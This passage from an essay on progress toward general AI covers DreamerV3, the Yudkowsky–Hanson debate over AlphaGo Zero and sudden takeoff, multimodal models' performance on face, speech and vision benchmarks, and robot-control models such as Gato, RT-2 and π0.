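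The earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), qualifies the claim of a single configuration. The learning rate and most other settings were the same everywhere. But the networks had 12 million weights for the simulated robots and 200 million for everything else, and the amount of training per step of experience varied by a factor of 32 between groups of tasks. The team says it chose the smaller network for speed and that the larger one did no better on the robots. It set the amount of training to suit the number of steps each group allowed.

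The most striking result was in Minecraft, a first-person game set in a vast, randomly generated world. To obtain a diamond, a player has to collect or make a series of items, from a log to an iron pickaxe, and then find the diamond underground. DreamerV3 was the first program to do this without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks, and it used its default settings. It needed one graphics processor for nine days, whereas an earlier OpenAI system that had learned from recordings of people used 720 for the same length of time.

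People still helped in other ways. Hafner and colleagues rewarded the program the first time it obtained each of 12 items on the way to the diamond. They also made blocks easier to break, because a program that acts partly at random seldom holds a key down long enough to break one. Every run found at least one diamond during training, but by the end, DreamerV3 was getting one in only 0.4% of its attempts, which lasted up to 30 minutes each. Experienced players usually need about 20 minutes to get one. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that the program's memory may not retain information long enough.

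Rare rewards also remained a problem in Atari games. DreamerV3 scored 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for a human player, and 0 on Pitfall, compared with 6,464. More specialised methods had already done better. *Learning to Play* describes a 2020 system that succeeded on 57 Atari games using a component that managed how it learned each one.

DreamerV3 trained new networks for every task, and Hafner and colleagues left a single world model for all domains to future research. Other groups have begun work on this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TD-MPC2, a 2024 method that also plans with a learned model and has trained one large agent to do many continuous-control tasks. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites TD-MPC2 and a 2026 follow-up as examples of training one world model on many tasks at once, which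 aims to outperform models trained on a single task.

### Where these systems stand on the scale

| System | Tasks | Step reached | What people supplied for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013) | 7 Atari games | 2, apart from one setting in one game | The game, its score and a new run |
| DQN (2015) | 49 Atari games | 2 | The game, its score and a new run |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | None, since it had only one task | Exact rules |
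| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go | About 2 | Exact rules and a new run |
| DreamerV3 | More than 150 tasks | 2 within each group of tasks, and nearly 2 across all of them | A simulator, rewards and a new run |
| TD-MPC2's multi-task agent | Many continuous-control tasks | 3 | Data and rewards, during joint training |

These placings apply only to the tasks that each system did well. If a jointly trained world model beats equivalent models trained on one task each, it reaches step 4. Gato, a DeepMind model trained on demonstrations of many tasks, also uses the same weights for all of them.

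Step 2 is stronger evidence than step 1 because people do less of the work. Hafner and colleagues say that moving an algorithm from video games to robotics usually takes a lot of expertise and experimentation, so an algorithm that doesn't need this is more surprising. But DQN had reached step 2 on Atari games by February 2015, and AGI did not arrive in the next five years, so that achievement was not a decisive sign that AGI was near. DreamerV3 covers a wider range of tasks, but all of them were in simulators that the researchers could run for as long as they liked.

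### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had begun in 2008, mainly about whether a single AI system might improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. They called this "foom". Yudkowsky thought it was likely and might take weeks or hours. Hanson expected AI to improve through the combined work of many organisations, as most technology does. They disagreed partly about what makes a system capable. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, meaning the basic design of the whole system, including how it learns. Hanson thought that accumulated knowledge and many detailed improvements mattered more.

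Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side. People had developed Go strategy over centuries and taught it to children from an early age, yet DeepMind's program became stronger when the company discarded all of it. DeepMind had done this with a simple design, without needing specialised components from other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being unable to challenge a professional to far surpassing any human, without any AI having to redesign itself.

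He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He replied that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. If his opponents now believed that the real world contained facts no AI could learn quickly, he wanted them to state this as an assumption so that everyone could look for evidence against it.

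Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people. Sorting methods can order any list, and linear regression can make predictions from almost any table of figures, yet these tools have not brought AGI close. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, and he doubted it was the last one needed, or nearly the last. Most large software systems combine simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems with very broad abilities, such as the human brain.

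Their disagreement therefore depends on how many more general tools AGI needs, which neither of them knew. Finding one would complete a third of the remaining work if AGI needs three, but only a third of 1% if it needs 300. AlphaGo Zero's success at Go can't settle which is true, so Hanson was right that it was weak evidence. But he was too quick to treat it as just another tool. It replaced several components of the earlier AlphaGo and played better without them, which is somewhat more likely if simple designs are enough than if capability comes from accumulated detail.

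Large language models later provided the kind of evidence Hanson asked for, since their abilities are much broader than those of any game-playing program. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post several years after it appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that many of the same things could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used a standard transformer, did many tasks without task-specific training and improved a great deal when OpenAI simply made the model bigger. This supports Yudkowsky's point about simple architectures. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, the sort of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without.

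### Tomasik on small worlds

Tomasik made a different objection in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He argued that success in simple games provides little evidence about whether an extremely powerful AGI could appear within a decade or two, because the worlds of these games are small and fully specified. In Go or Space Invaders, the whole world fits on a flat grid and the program can consider every possible action. DQN had an output for each one. The real world is huge and varied, nobody can observe all of it at once, and the range of possible actions is almost unlimited. Tomasik calculated that there are more strings of fewer than 50 letters than atoms in the observable universe, so a program that writes even a short message can't have a separate output for each possible message.

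In his view, such a world requires planning at several levels of detail, with broad goals that break down into smaller ones. He thought the hardest part of AGI was building an agent that could work out which of its abilities to use to reach a goal, a problem close to step 6. None of the game-playing systems had to do this, because the designers chose both the goal and the abilities.

Tomasik also disputed Yudkowsky's description of DQN as a general program that made specialised ones unnecessary. He agreed that a new general tool can sometimes replace many specialised tools. But few people had tried hard to write programs for most Atari games, so DQN had weak competition. On Ms. Pac-Man it scored below human level, and in 2017 Microsoft researchers mastered that game by concentrating on it alone. Researchers later improved on DQN's score at Montezuma's Revenge by adding "curiosity", a reward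 for exploring. Tomasik saw this as progress through small changes. He thought one system could handle Go without outside help because the problem was so limited, but that a system for real-world problems would depend on services such as Google Search, whose data no small team could reproduce.

Parts of this argument have become weaker since Tomasik last updated his essay in January 2019. DreamerV3 can find diamonds, though rarely, in Minecraft, which is three-dimensional and only partly visible to the player. His example about strings of letters has turned out to be a smaller obstacle than it looked, because language models produce text one short piece at a time and never have to compare all the possible messages. But Tomasik was right to doubt that scaling up reinforcement learning in games would be enough. The systems with the broadest abilities got most of their knowledge from human text,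 and Hafner and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way to improve them beyond what that text demonstrates.

### How near and how sudden

How near AGI is and how suddenly it will arrive are separate questions. AGI could develop gradually over the next three years, through small improvements, or emerge within a single week fifty years from now. Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly argued about suddenness. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their debate, records that both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century but were very unsure when.

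AlphaGo Zero's three days of training show that a program can improve very quickly once someone has found the right method, but not how long it will take to find the right method for general intelligence. Yudkowsky gives no date for AGI in his post and says that AlphaGo clearly isn't an AGI, so someone could accept his whole interpretation of AlphaGo Zero and still think AGI was a long way off. Hanson had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, but he based this on the average rate across all areas of AI, not on his argument about architecture.

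The number of missing insights matters to both questions. In the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, while Hanson thought most useful tools needed thousands of small ones. If Yudkowsky was right, AGI would probably come sooner and more suddenly, and each general algorithm would be a significant step towards it. If Hanson was right, algorithms that each learn many games would be common long before AGI, so seeing one would be little evidence that AGI is near (a likelihood ratio close to one).

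### How a later review scored them

The review compares the debate's testable predictions with later events, considering what would have surprised someone who believed each side. It concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall.

| Question | Which side the review favours |
|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, lead to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said it wouldn't |
| Would AI come before computer emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who expected AI first |
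| Would AI systems be able to share what they had learned? | Hanson, who expected this to become easier |
| Would improvements to one AI project help others? | Hanson, who said they would |
| Would progress depend more on ideas or on computing power? | Hanson, who put more weight on computing power |
| Would AI need the knowledge that people had accumulated? | Unclear |
| Would simple architectures work across many domains? | Unclear, because Yudkowsky did not plainly predict it |

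On the question about human knowledge, the review counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky and language models as evidence for Hanson. It also counts two later game-playing systems in Hanson's favour because they supposedly needed human games to get started. DeepMind's StarCraft II program did, but OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against itself. Language models are stronger evidence for Hanson because they can do much more than any game-playing program.

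The result depends on how much weight each question gets and how a reader interprets statements from 2008. Two commenters disagreed with the review about whether AI systems can share what they have learned. They pointed out that developers mostly train new models from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

One commenter was willing to pick a winner on only two groups of issues, giving Yudkowsky an obvious advantage on very general architectures and AI arriving soon, and Hanson one on the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. By this judgement, Yudkowsky was ahead on the issues that matter most to how near AGI is, even though the review as a whole slightly favours Hanson. However, the commenter was drawing on AI in general, and language models had done more than game-playing programs to change people's expectations.

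## Can one model recognise faces, understand speech and see?

DQN and DreamerV3 learned from pictures, scores and joint readings, but neither dealt with speech. A photograph is a grid of colours, a recording is a long series of air-pressure readings and a sentence is a string of characters. For decades engineers used a different kind of network for each. Most general models now use one kind, the transformer, for all three. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for translating text.

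### How a transformer handles all three

A transformer works on tokens. Each token is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that represents a small piece of the input:

- For text, software splits a sentence into words and parts of words and looks up a list for each one in a table.
- For a picture, it cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies the pixel values in each square by weights to get a list.
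- For sound, it measures how loud each pitch is in short slices of the recording and converts those measurements in a similar way.

Each token also carries information about its position. The main network can then apply the same weights to every token, whichever sense it came from.

The central operation is attention, which lets each token collect information from the others. The network multiplies each token by three sets of weights to get three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with every token's key. The better the match, the larger the other token's share in the update:

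share of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) ÷ the sum of this quantity over all tokens

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i, d is the length of the lists, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The network then multiplies each value by its share and adds the products.

Suppose someone uploads a video of a dog and asks which animal it is. The model compares the query of the token for "animal" with the keys of a square of fur, a square of grass and a slice of barking, and the scores (q · kᵢ / √d) are 2, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 1 and 7.4, which gives shares of 47%, 6% and 47%. The "animal" token now contains information from both the image and the sound. A small conventional network then processes each token separately, and the model repeats both steps in dozens of layers.

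Like the toy network, attention isn't built to treat neighbouring parts of a picture as related, so a transformer usually needs more training data than a network designed for images.

### From Perceiver to today's models

Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every token with every other. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels makes 196 tokens if each is a 16-pixel square, which requires about 38,000 comparisons per layer. If every pixel were a token, it would require 2.5 billion. DeepMind's Perceiver (2021) reduced this to about 26 million by using a small fixed set of tokens, such as 512, to collect information from all the pixels. Perceiver could therefore work directly on pixels, sound or three-dimensional scans, without its designers having to decide how to divide each kind of input into tokens, but they still trained it separately for each task.

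Perceiver offered a shared architecture, and data2vec added a shared training method. Earlier methods hid part of the input and trained the network to predict something specific to that kind of data, such as a missing word or a unit of speech. *data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used the same type of target for every kind of data. One copy of the network processes the whole input and produces an internal description of it. Another copy receives the input with parts hidden and learns to predict that description. Like Perceiver, data2vec still required training a separate network for each kind of data.

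Current models combine the senses in one trained system. To build many open models, developers connect a language model to a separate network that already processes images, then train the two on captioned pictures and later on questions and answers about pictures. Google instead trained Gemini on text, images, sound and video together from the start. In both cases, most of the training consists of predicting the next token. Image and video generators usually learn by removing noise that was added to captioned pictures.

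### Faces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of specialised face recognition. It measures how well submitted algorithms confirm that two photographs show the same person and find a person in a large gallery. Accuracy rose quickly in the 2010s, and NIST found in 2019 that at least 30 developers had beaten the best algorithm of late 2013. ID Tech Wire credits the gains to convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Specialised face recognition therefore improved largely because developers adopted a general learning method and trained it on faces.

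By 2023 an algorithm from the company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in NIST's test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Searching a gallery of that size is much harder than comparing two photographs, because a system that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 10,000 would return 1,200 wrong people per search. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its latest entry came first in the same category in August 2026 and made over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that its competitors are close behind.

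General models are far worse at recognising faces than specialised networks, at least among those that researchers have tested under the same conditions. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) showed open models pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair was of the same person. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares a specialised network with Qwen2-VL-7B, the general model with the best average.

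| Pairs of photographs | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs from the web | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Both from the front | 93.1% | 99.99% |
| One from the front, one in profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Very different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Thirty years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | 81.1% | 97.3% |

On ordinary photographs, the general model made about 40 times as many mistakes as the specialist. It also did worse than DeepFace had on the same collection in 2014, and worse than a typical adult. People score about 97.5% on closely cropped versions of the photographs.

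These failures could reflect inability or refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, its 2023 image-reading model, to refuse to identify people in photographs, and the video generator Seedance 2.5 has a filter that rejects clips with unblurred faces. We can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have recognised the person. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's results are easier to interpret because they did not ask the models to name anyone. One model scored exactly 50% on all six tests, the score it would get by giving the same answer every time, whether from inability or caution. But Qwen2-VL-7B did well on easy pairs and got worse as the pose or age difference grew, which inability explains much better than caution does.

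Larger models did not solve the problem. InternVL3 averaged 72.1% with 8 billion weights and 72.6% with 38 billion. Extra training on face-related tasks raised the smaller version only to 74.0%. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel suggest that models trained on general data learn to describe a person's appearance but not to pick out the details that distinguish one person from another. Few captions on the web describe how two similar-looking people differ.

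The general models' accuracy also varied more across demographic groups. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 76.7% on pairs of white faces and 60.4% on pairs of African faces, while the specialist scored at least 97.7% on all four groups tested. However, Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that specialists still show differences between groups in NIST's latest results.

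Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not test commercial models because of the licences on the photographs, and the open models they tested are now more than a year old. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) included two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a multiple-choice test of 14 face-related tasks, and found a lot of room for improvement. These results don't show whether today's best models have reached the human standard on faces.

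### Speech

General models have come much closer to specialised ones in speech recognition. When Google introduced Gemini in December 2023, it reported a word error rate of 7.6% for Gemini Pro on short recordings in 62 languages, compared with 11.8% for Google's specialised speech model and 17.6% for OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech model. Part of this lead came from including recordings made for the same benchmark in Gemini's training data. Without them, its error rate was 15.8%, better than Whisper's but worse than that of Google's specialised model.

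*Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) ranks speech recognition systems on several sets of English recordings, and by March 2026 it covered 86 models from 26 organisations. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, which also handles text and images, took first place in February 2025 with an average error rate of 6.14%. That July, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, which is built for speech, reached 5.63%, or about one fewer error per 200 words. Canary-Qwen also contains a general language model that helps it choose plausible words.

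Error rates vary widely around these averages. Canary-Qwen got 1.6% of words wrong in clear audiobook recordings but about 10% in meetings, where people interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished. People find such speech difficult too. In a 2016 Microsoft study, professional transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong in telephone conversations between strangers and 11.3% in calls between friends and relatives. By that standard, the best systems are at or near human level on ordinary English.

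Noise is a better test of whether a system has learned speech or only the conditions of its training recordings. Whisper's developers compared it with 14 models trained on audiobooks while gradually adding the sound of a crowded pub. Many of the audiobook models were more accurate than Whisper when there was little noise, but all of them did worse when the noise was loud. Whisper's advantage came from the breadth of its training data, 680,000 hours of varied recordings from the web, though all of it was speech.

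Specialised systems still do better on less common languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech system from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages, compared with Whisper's 99. It does much better than Whisper on languages with few recordings, where Whisper's errors are concentrated. Speakers of an unsupported language can add it by supplying a few transcribed recordings. This is close to the speech test for step 5 on the scale of generality, so a system can learn flexibly within one sense without being general across senses.

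Transcription is only part of understanding speech. A specialised transcription model could write down a joke perfectly without being able to explain it. A general model can use the same weights it uses for text to answer questions about a recording, summarise an argument or follow a spoken instruction.

### Vision

The best models for describing pictures and the best models for drawing them are both useful for testing general vision. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, compared both kinds with specialised systems. They asked image generators to draw their answers, for example by colouring an object white and everything else black. The table shows the best result from a general model and the best from a specialised system. For the depth test, it leaves out one general model because its developers had trained it on depth examples.

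| Task | Best general model | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects (average miscount, lower is better) | 4.4 | 16.7 |
| Outlining the object that a question refers to (overlap) | 70.3% | 62.5% |
| Outlining objects in paintings (overlap) | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| Outlining objects in manga (overlap) | 55.9% | 18.0% |
| Outlining an object from a short description (overlap) | 70.7% | 79.4% |
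| Judging distances indoors (average error) | 11.2% | 4.5% |

Overlap is the area shared by the drawn and correct outlines, divided by the total area they cover. The specialised systems do best on ordinary photographs and at measuring distance, while the general models do best when a task needs broad knowledge or the pictures look unusual. The clearest case is manga, where a system trained mainly on photographs may not recognise a face drawn in a few lines, but an image generator has learned from pictures in many styles.

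In the counting test, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave its answer as a number. It had the smallest average miscount but sometimes made very large errors on crowded pictures. The image generator Nano Banana 2 put a red dot on every object it counted, and software then counted the dots. Its average miscount was higher, at 7.3, but it made fewer very large errors. The specialised counter did badly on both measures, probably because the test included many kinds of object that were rare in its training data.

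General models don't seem to have a special problem with spatial relations in these tests. The short descriptions in the table may use location, as in "the man on the left". Nano Banana Pro, a related generator, scored higher on these descriptions (70.7%) than on a similar set that bars such words (60.9%). The gap was similar for a specialised system using SAM 3, Meta's model for outlining objects.

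Image generators have more trouble with fine detail. Some redraw the scene instead of marking it, so objects move slightly and small patterns change. GPT-Image-1.5, for example, changed the designs on the bottle caps in one photograph. None of the generators could reliably show which way each surface in a picture was facing, although several produced images that looked convincing. General models are also slow. The fastest one that Di and colleagues timed on depth estimation processed 1.5 images a minute, compared with 828 for the specialised depth system.

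Some of these failures come from producing answers in the wrong format. GPT-Image-2's overlap score on one outlining test rose from 24.6% to 52.5% when the instructions specified a white object on a black background. To address this problem, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, gave Nano Banana Pro a little extra training on how to draw its answers. The resulting model, Vision Banana, uses the same weights for every task. Its average error in estimating which way surfaces face was 18.9 degrees, against 19.6 for the best specialised system. It also slightly beat specialised systems at estimating distances and at several kinds of outlining, and remained about as good at making pictures as before.

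The specialist models that Vision Banana beat had not trained on data from the same benchmarks. On Cityscapes, which tests labelling every part of a street scene, it scored 69.9% and SAM 3 scored 65.2%, but a system trained on Cityscapes scored 84.2%. The method also works with image generators other than Google's. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) applied it to publicly available ones and beat the original on Cityscapes. One of its techniques is to have the model label a picture several times with different colour codes and take a majority vote.

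### Visual tasks without special training

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's video generator Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges and solve simple mazes. Given a picture and a written instruction, it generates a video of the task being carried out. Nobody had explicitly trained it for these tasks, but its enormous training set may have contained similar ones.

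Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, avoided this problem by inventing a rule for changing colours, with red, green and blue each measured from 0 to 255. The new red is 255 minus the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red plus 128, starting again from 0 after 255. A colour of (200, 50, 30) becomes (225, 50, 72). Even with the rule written out in the instructions, the video model Gemini Omni 1.1 did no better than if it had left the picture unchanged. Without any change to the model's weights, one worked example reduced its error in 31 of the 32 ways the researchers presented the task with still images, and four examples reduced it further in 28 of them.

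Much of the benefit from the examples must have come from showing what the answer should look like, so the result is weaker evidence of step 5 than it appears. An example with only the finished picture helped almost as much as a pair that included the original, even though it can't show how each colour changes. Hochlehnert and colleagues found stronger signs of learning on mazes and on grids whose cells change according to a rule, where Gemini Omni 1.1's errors fell more gradually as it received more examples. On some tasks, though, extra examples made the results worse because the models mixed up elements from different examples. Both video models they tested still trailed specialised systems.

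### Does training on one sense help another?

Seeing a speaker's lips helps both people and machines recognise speech in a noisy room. Shi, Hsu and Mohamed reported in 2022 that adding video of the speaker's mouth reduced a speech system's average word error rate in noise from 25.8% to 5.8%. The system had more information while it was processing the speech, so this large improvement isn't transfer.

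In a more relevant experiment in 2021, Lu and colleagues took a network trained only on text, froze most of its weights and trained the rest to classify small pictures. It was right about 68% of the time, compared with about 62% for a network whose frozen weights were random. Rothermel and colleagues later found that Lu's team had overstated the value of freezing the weights because they had not properly tuned how much the weights changed at each training step. With better tuning, the earlier training on text still helped or made no difference, as long as the researchers trained all the weights on the new task.

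Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) trained models on pairs drawn from seven kinds of data, including text, speech and images. Small models tended to do worse when trained on two kinds together than on one alone, but this effect weakened as the models and datasets grew. A model with 30 billion weights, trained on both speech and text, did better than equivalent models trained on only one of them. Training on one kind of data can therefore help with another, but in these experiments the benefit was modest and depended on scale.

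Vision Banana suggests a larger benefit within vision, since a model that had learned mainly to make pictures needed little extra training to interpret them. But Gabeur and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model without the picture-making stage, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The benefit is also not automatic. Di and colleagues also tried three models designed to both understand and generate images, and none produced a usable outline, depth map or count. They returned the original picture with something like a colour filter over it.

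### Where this leaves the perception half of the milestone

| System | Tasks | Step reached | What keeps it from a higher step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiver and data2vec | Several kinds of input | 1 | A separate training run for each |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Speech and vision | Almost 3 | Separate add-on weights for each sense |
| Vision Banana | Many visual tasks | 3, within vision | No controlled test of transfer |
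| Gemini | Speech and vision | 3 | No controlled test of transfer, and no proof of adult-level face recognition |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 | Visual tasks | 3 on the tasks it does well, with signs of 5 | Examples may mainly clarify the format |

Read literally, the milestone requires only step 1, which perception reached years ago. The best face recognisers, speech systems and vision models are all neural networks trained by essentially the same correction rule. If one set of weights must do all three tasks, general models have met the milestone for speech and most of vision but have not been shown to meet it for faces. Companies have little reason to close that gap, because specialised face recognition already works very well and many companies don't want their assistants to identify strangers. The gap is therefore weak evidence of a limit on the learning algorithm.

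The specialists' advantage in speed matters even less, since a slow system can still be an AGI, though speed does make a mixture of general and specialised systems more attractive to companies, as Drexler's model would predict. Their advantage from training on data for a particular job is more important. Such training accounts for the 14-point advantage on Cityscapes, and recordings halved Gemini's error rate on its multilingual test. Someone had to collect and label that data, which isn't possible for tasks that leave few records.

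## Can the same model also control a body?

A transformer can produce movements the same way it produces words, once the movements are turned into tokens. DeepMind did this in 2022 with Gato, whose single set of weights could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes training Gato on 604 tasks, most of them control tasks in simulators, and connects its design to Mountcastle's view of the cortex.

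### How Gato turned movements into tokens

Gato represented its inputs and outputs as whole numbers. Each piece of a word had a number from 0 to 31,999. A robot's commands are continuous values, so the team divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and numbered them from 32,000 to 33,023. A motor command of 0.25 falls in bin 640, so it is represented as 32,640. Each bin is about 0.002 wide, so the rounding loses little precision.

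To control the arm, Gato took in camera images and joint readings as tokens and predicted the next command one number at a time. Software turned the numbers into a movement, the arm carried it out, and the cameras supplied new images. This loop ran 20 times a second, which limited Gato to about 1.2 billion weights, less than 1% as many as GPT-3. Many tasks looked alike, so the team usually gave Gato a recording of a successful attempt to show which task to do.

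Gato learned its simulated tasks by predicting the recorded actions of other programs, which had already learned those tasks by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. Its breadth therefore depended on specialised training that had already succeeded. A network that learned all the tasks from rewards would have been stronger evidence for a general learning algorithm.

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0% and the specialised program scores 100%. It matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games, while a network of the same size that Reed and colleagues trained on Atari alone did so on 44. Atari made up about a fifth of Gato's training data, so this gap could come from less training on Atari, from interference from other tasks that share the same weights, or from both.

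Gato controlled a robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one. It made 200 attempts with each of five sets of shapes that were not in its training data, and did about as well as a system built only for stacking. It succeeded 24.5% of the time on one set, compared with 23% for the stacking system, and 66.5% of the time on another, compared with 66%.

### Did learning one task help with another?

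Reed and colleagues tested transfer by leaving four tasks out of the training data and then giving smaller versions of Gato a few demonstrations of each.

| New task | Effect of earlier training on everything | Effect of earlier training on pictures and text only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Helped most | None |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Helped most, by a small margin | Made it worse |
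| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Helped, but no more than training on mazes alone | Helped |
| Boxing on the Atari | None: an untrained network did better | None |

Captions and photographs seem to have helped only in the maze, whose images look fairly natural. The team explained the failure in the boxing game by noting that it looks unlike anything else in the data.

One result on the real arm looks much stronger. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to record, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already learned from many thousands of recordings of the same kind of arm stacking red on blue, and the team added some simulated demonstrations of the new task. The experiment shows transfer between two very similar tasks, and provides little evidence about whether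 playing Atari or reading web pages helps a robot.

### "The Game is Over"

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, saw the model as a sign that AGI no longer needed new ideas. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over," he wrote on Twitter. The Decoder's *Deepmind* reported that he thought the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data.

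In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus replied that these systems sometimes performed brilliantly and sometimes showed complete incomprehension. For example, the image generator DALL-E 2 struggled to draw a red cube on top of a blue one. He argued that neural networks had failed in the same ways since critics described the problem in 1988, and that success on a few problems did not guarantee success on the rest. He thought AI researchers would need to learn from how people reason and understand the physical world.

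Murray Shanahan, a colleague of De Freitas at DeepMind, was also sceptical. He allowed that scale might be enough but saw very little in Gato to suggest it. LeCun thought some fundamental concepts were missing and that nobody yet knew what they were, according to O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*.

The sceptics judged Gato itself more accurately. A person who can put a red block on a blue one needs no practice to put a blue block on a green one, whereas Gato needed hundreds of demonstrations and still failed 40% of the time. But de Freitas's forecast has held up better than anyone had reason to expect from Gato's results. Much larger general models now construct mathematical proofs and, in the latest robot tests, control arms they were not built for. Their developers changed the training methods as well as the size, however, and de Freitas's own list included better memory and "innovative data",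 so it is hard to say how much of the progress counts as the result of scale alone.

### From web pages to motor commands

Gato trained on all its kinds of data together from the start. Most later systems begin with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web data to answer questions about pictures. Developers then train it on recordings of robots, usually steered remotely by a person, until it responds to a picture and an instruction with a movement. The result is called a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

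Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, made the idea widely known. It wrote each movement as a short string of numbers, the same way it would write a sentence. Seven numbers from 0 to 255 set the change in the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it opened, and one more signalled whether to stop. Its training on web data supplied knowledge that the robot recordings lacked. When told to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 could choose a plastic dinosaur from a group of toys.

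RT-2's developers ran more than 6,000 trials. In those with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1, which was trained mainly on robot data. RT-2 was also far larger, but size does not explain the whole improvement, because a large network trained from scratch on the robot data did very poorly. These results are much better evidence of transfer than Gato provided. RT-2 could apply a familiar grasp to an unfamiliar object, but it did not learn new kinds of motion from the web, and those still had to come from robot data.

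Writing movements as strings of numbers is also slow. One second of smooth movement for a two-armed robot can take 50 commands for each of 14 motors, or 700 numbers. A model that predicts them one at a time has to run 700 times. In October 2024 the American start-up Physical Intelligence released π0, which produces the whole set together by a method called flow matching.

Flow matching starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they describe a good movement. Suppose the hand should move 4 centimetres to the right and the random starting value is −2. The network estimates that the total change should be 6, and the software makes a tenth of that change, which gives −1.4. The network then estimates the total change again from the new value, and after ten such steps the value reaches 4. π0 adjusts all the numbers at once, so it needs about ten steps instead of 700.

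The random start also lets the model reproduce different demonstrated movements instead of averaging them. If the hand passes a cup on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the cup. With flow matching, some starting values lead to the left and others to the right.

π0 combined an existing vision-language model of 3 billion weights with 300 million new weights for actions, and learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data from seven kinds of robot. Google DeepMind's models added a step before the movement. Google DeepMind (2025) describes how Gemini Robotics 1.5 reasons in words first. If someone asks it to sort laundry by colour, it works out that white clothes belong in the white bin, then plans to pick up a red sweater, and only then moves the arm.

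### Unfamiliar rooms and new bodies

A robot that works only in the laboratory where it trained may have learned details of that laboratory rather than a general skill. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, a successor to π0, on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in three homes that were not in its training data. It had learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, together with web data and recordings of other robots. The more homes the training data covered, the better it did in new ones, and with about 100 it performed about as well as a version that had trained in the test homes. Removing the data from other robots made it considerably worse, which is further evidence of transfer. But the chores were of kinds it had practised, so the test mostly showed that it could work in new rooms, not that it could do new tasks.

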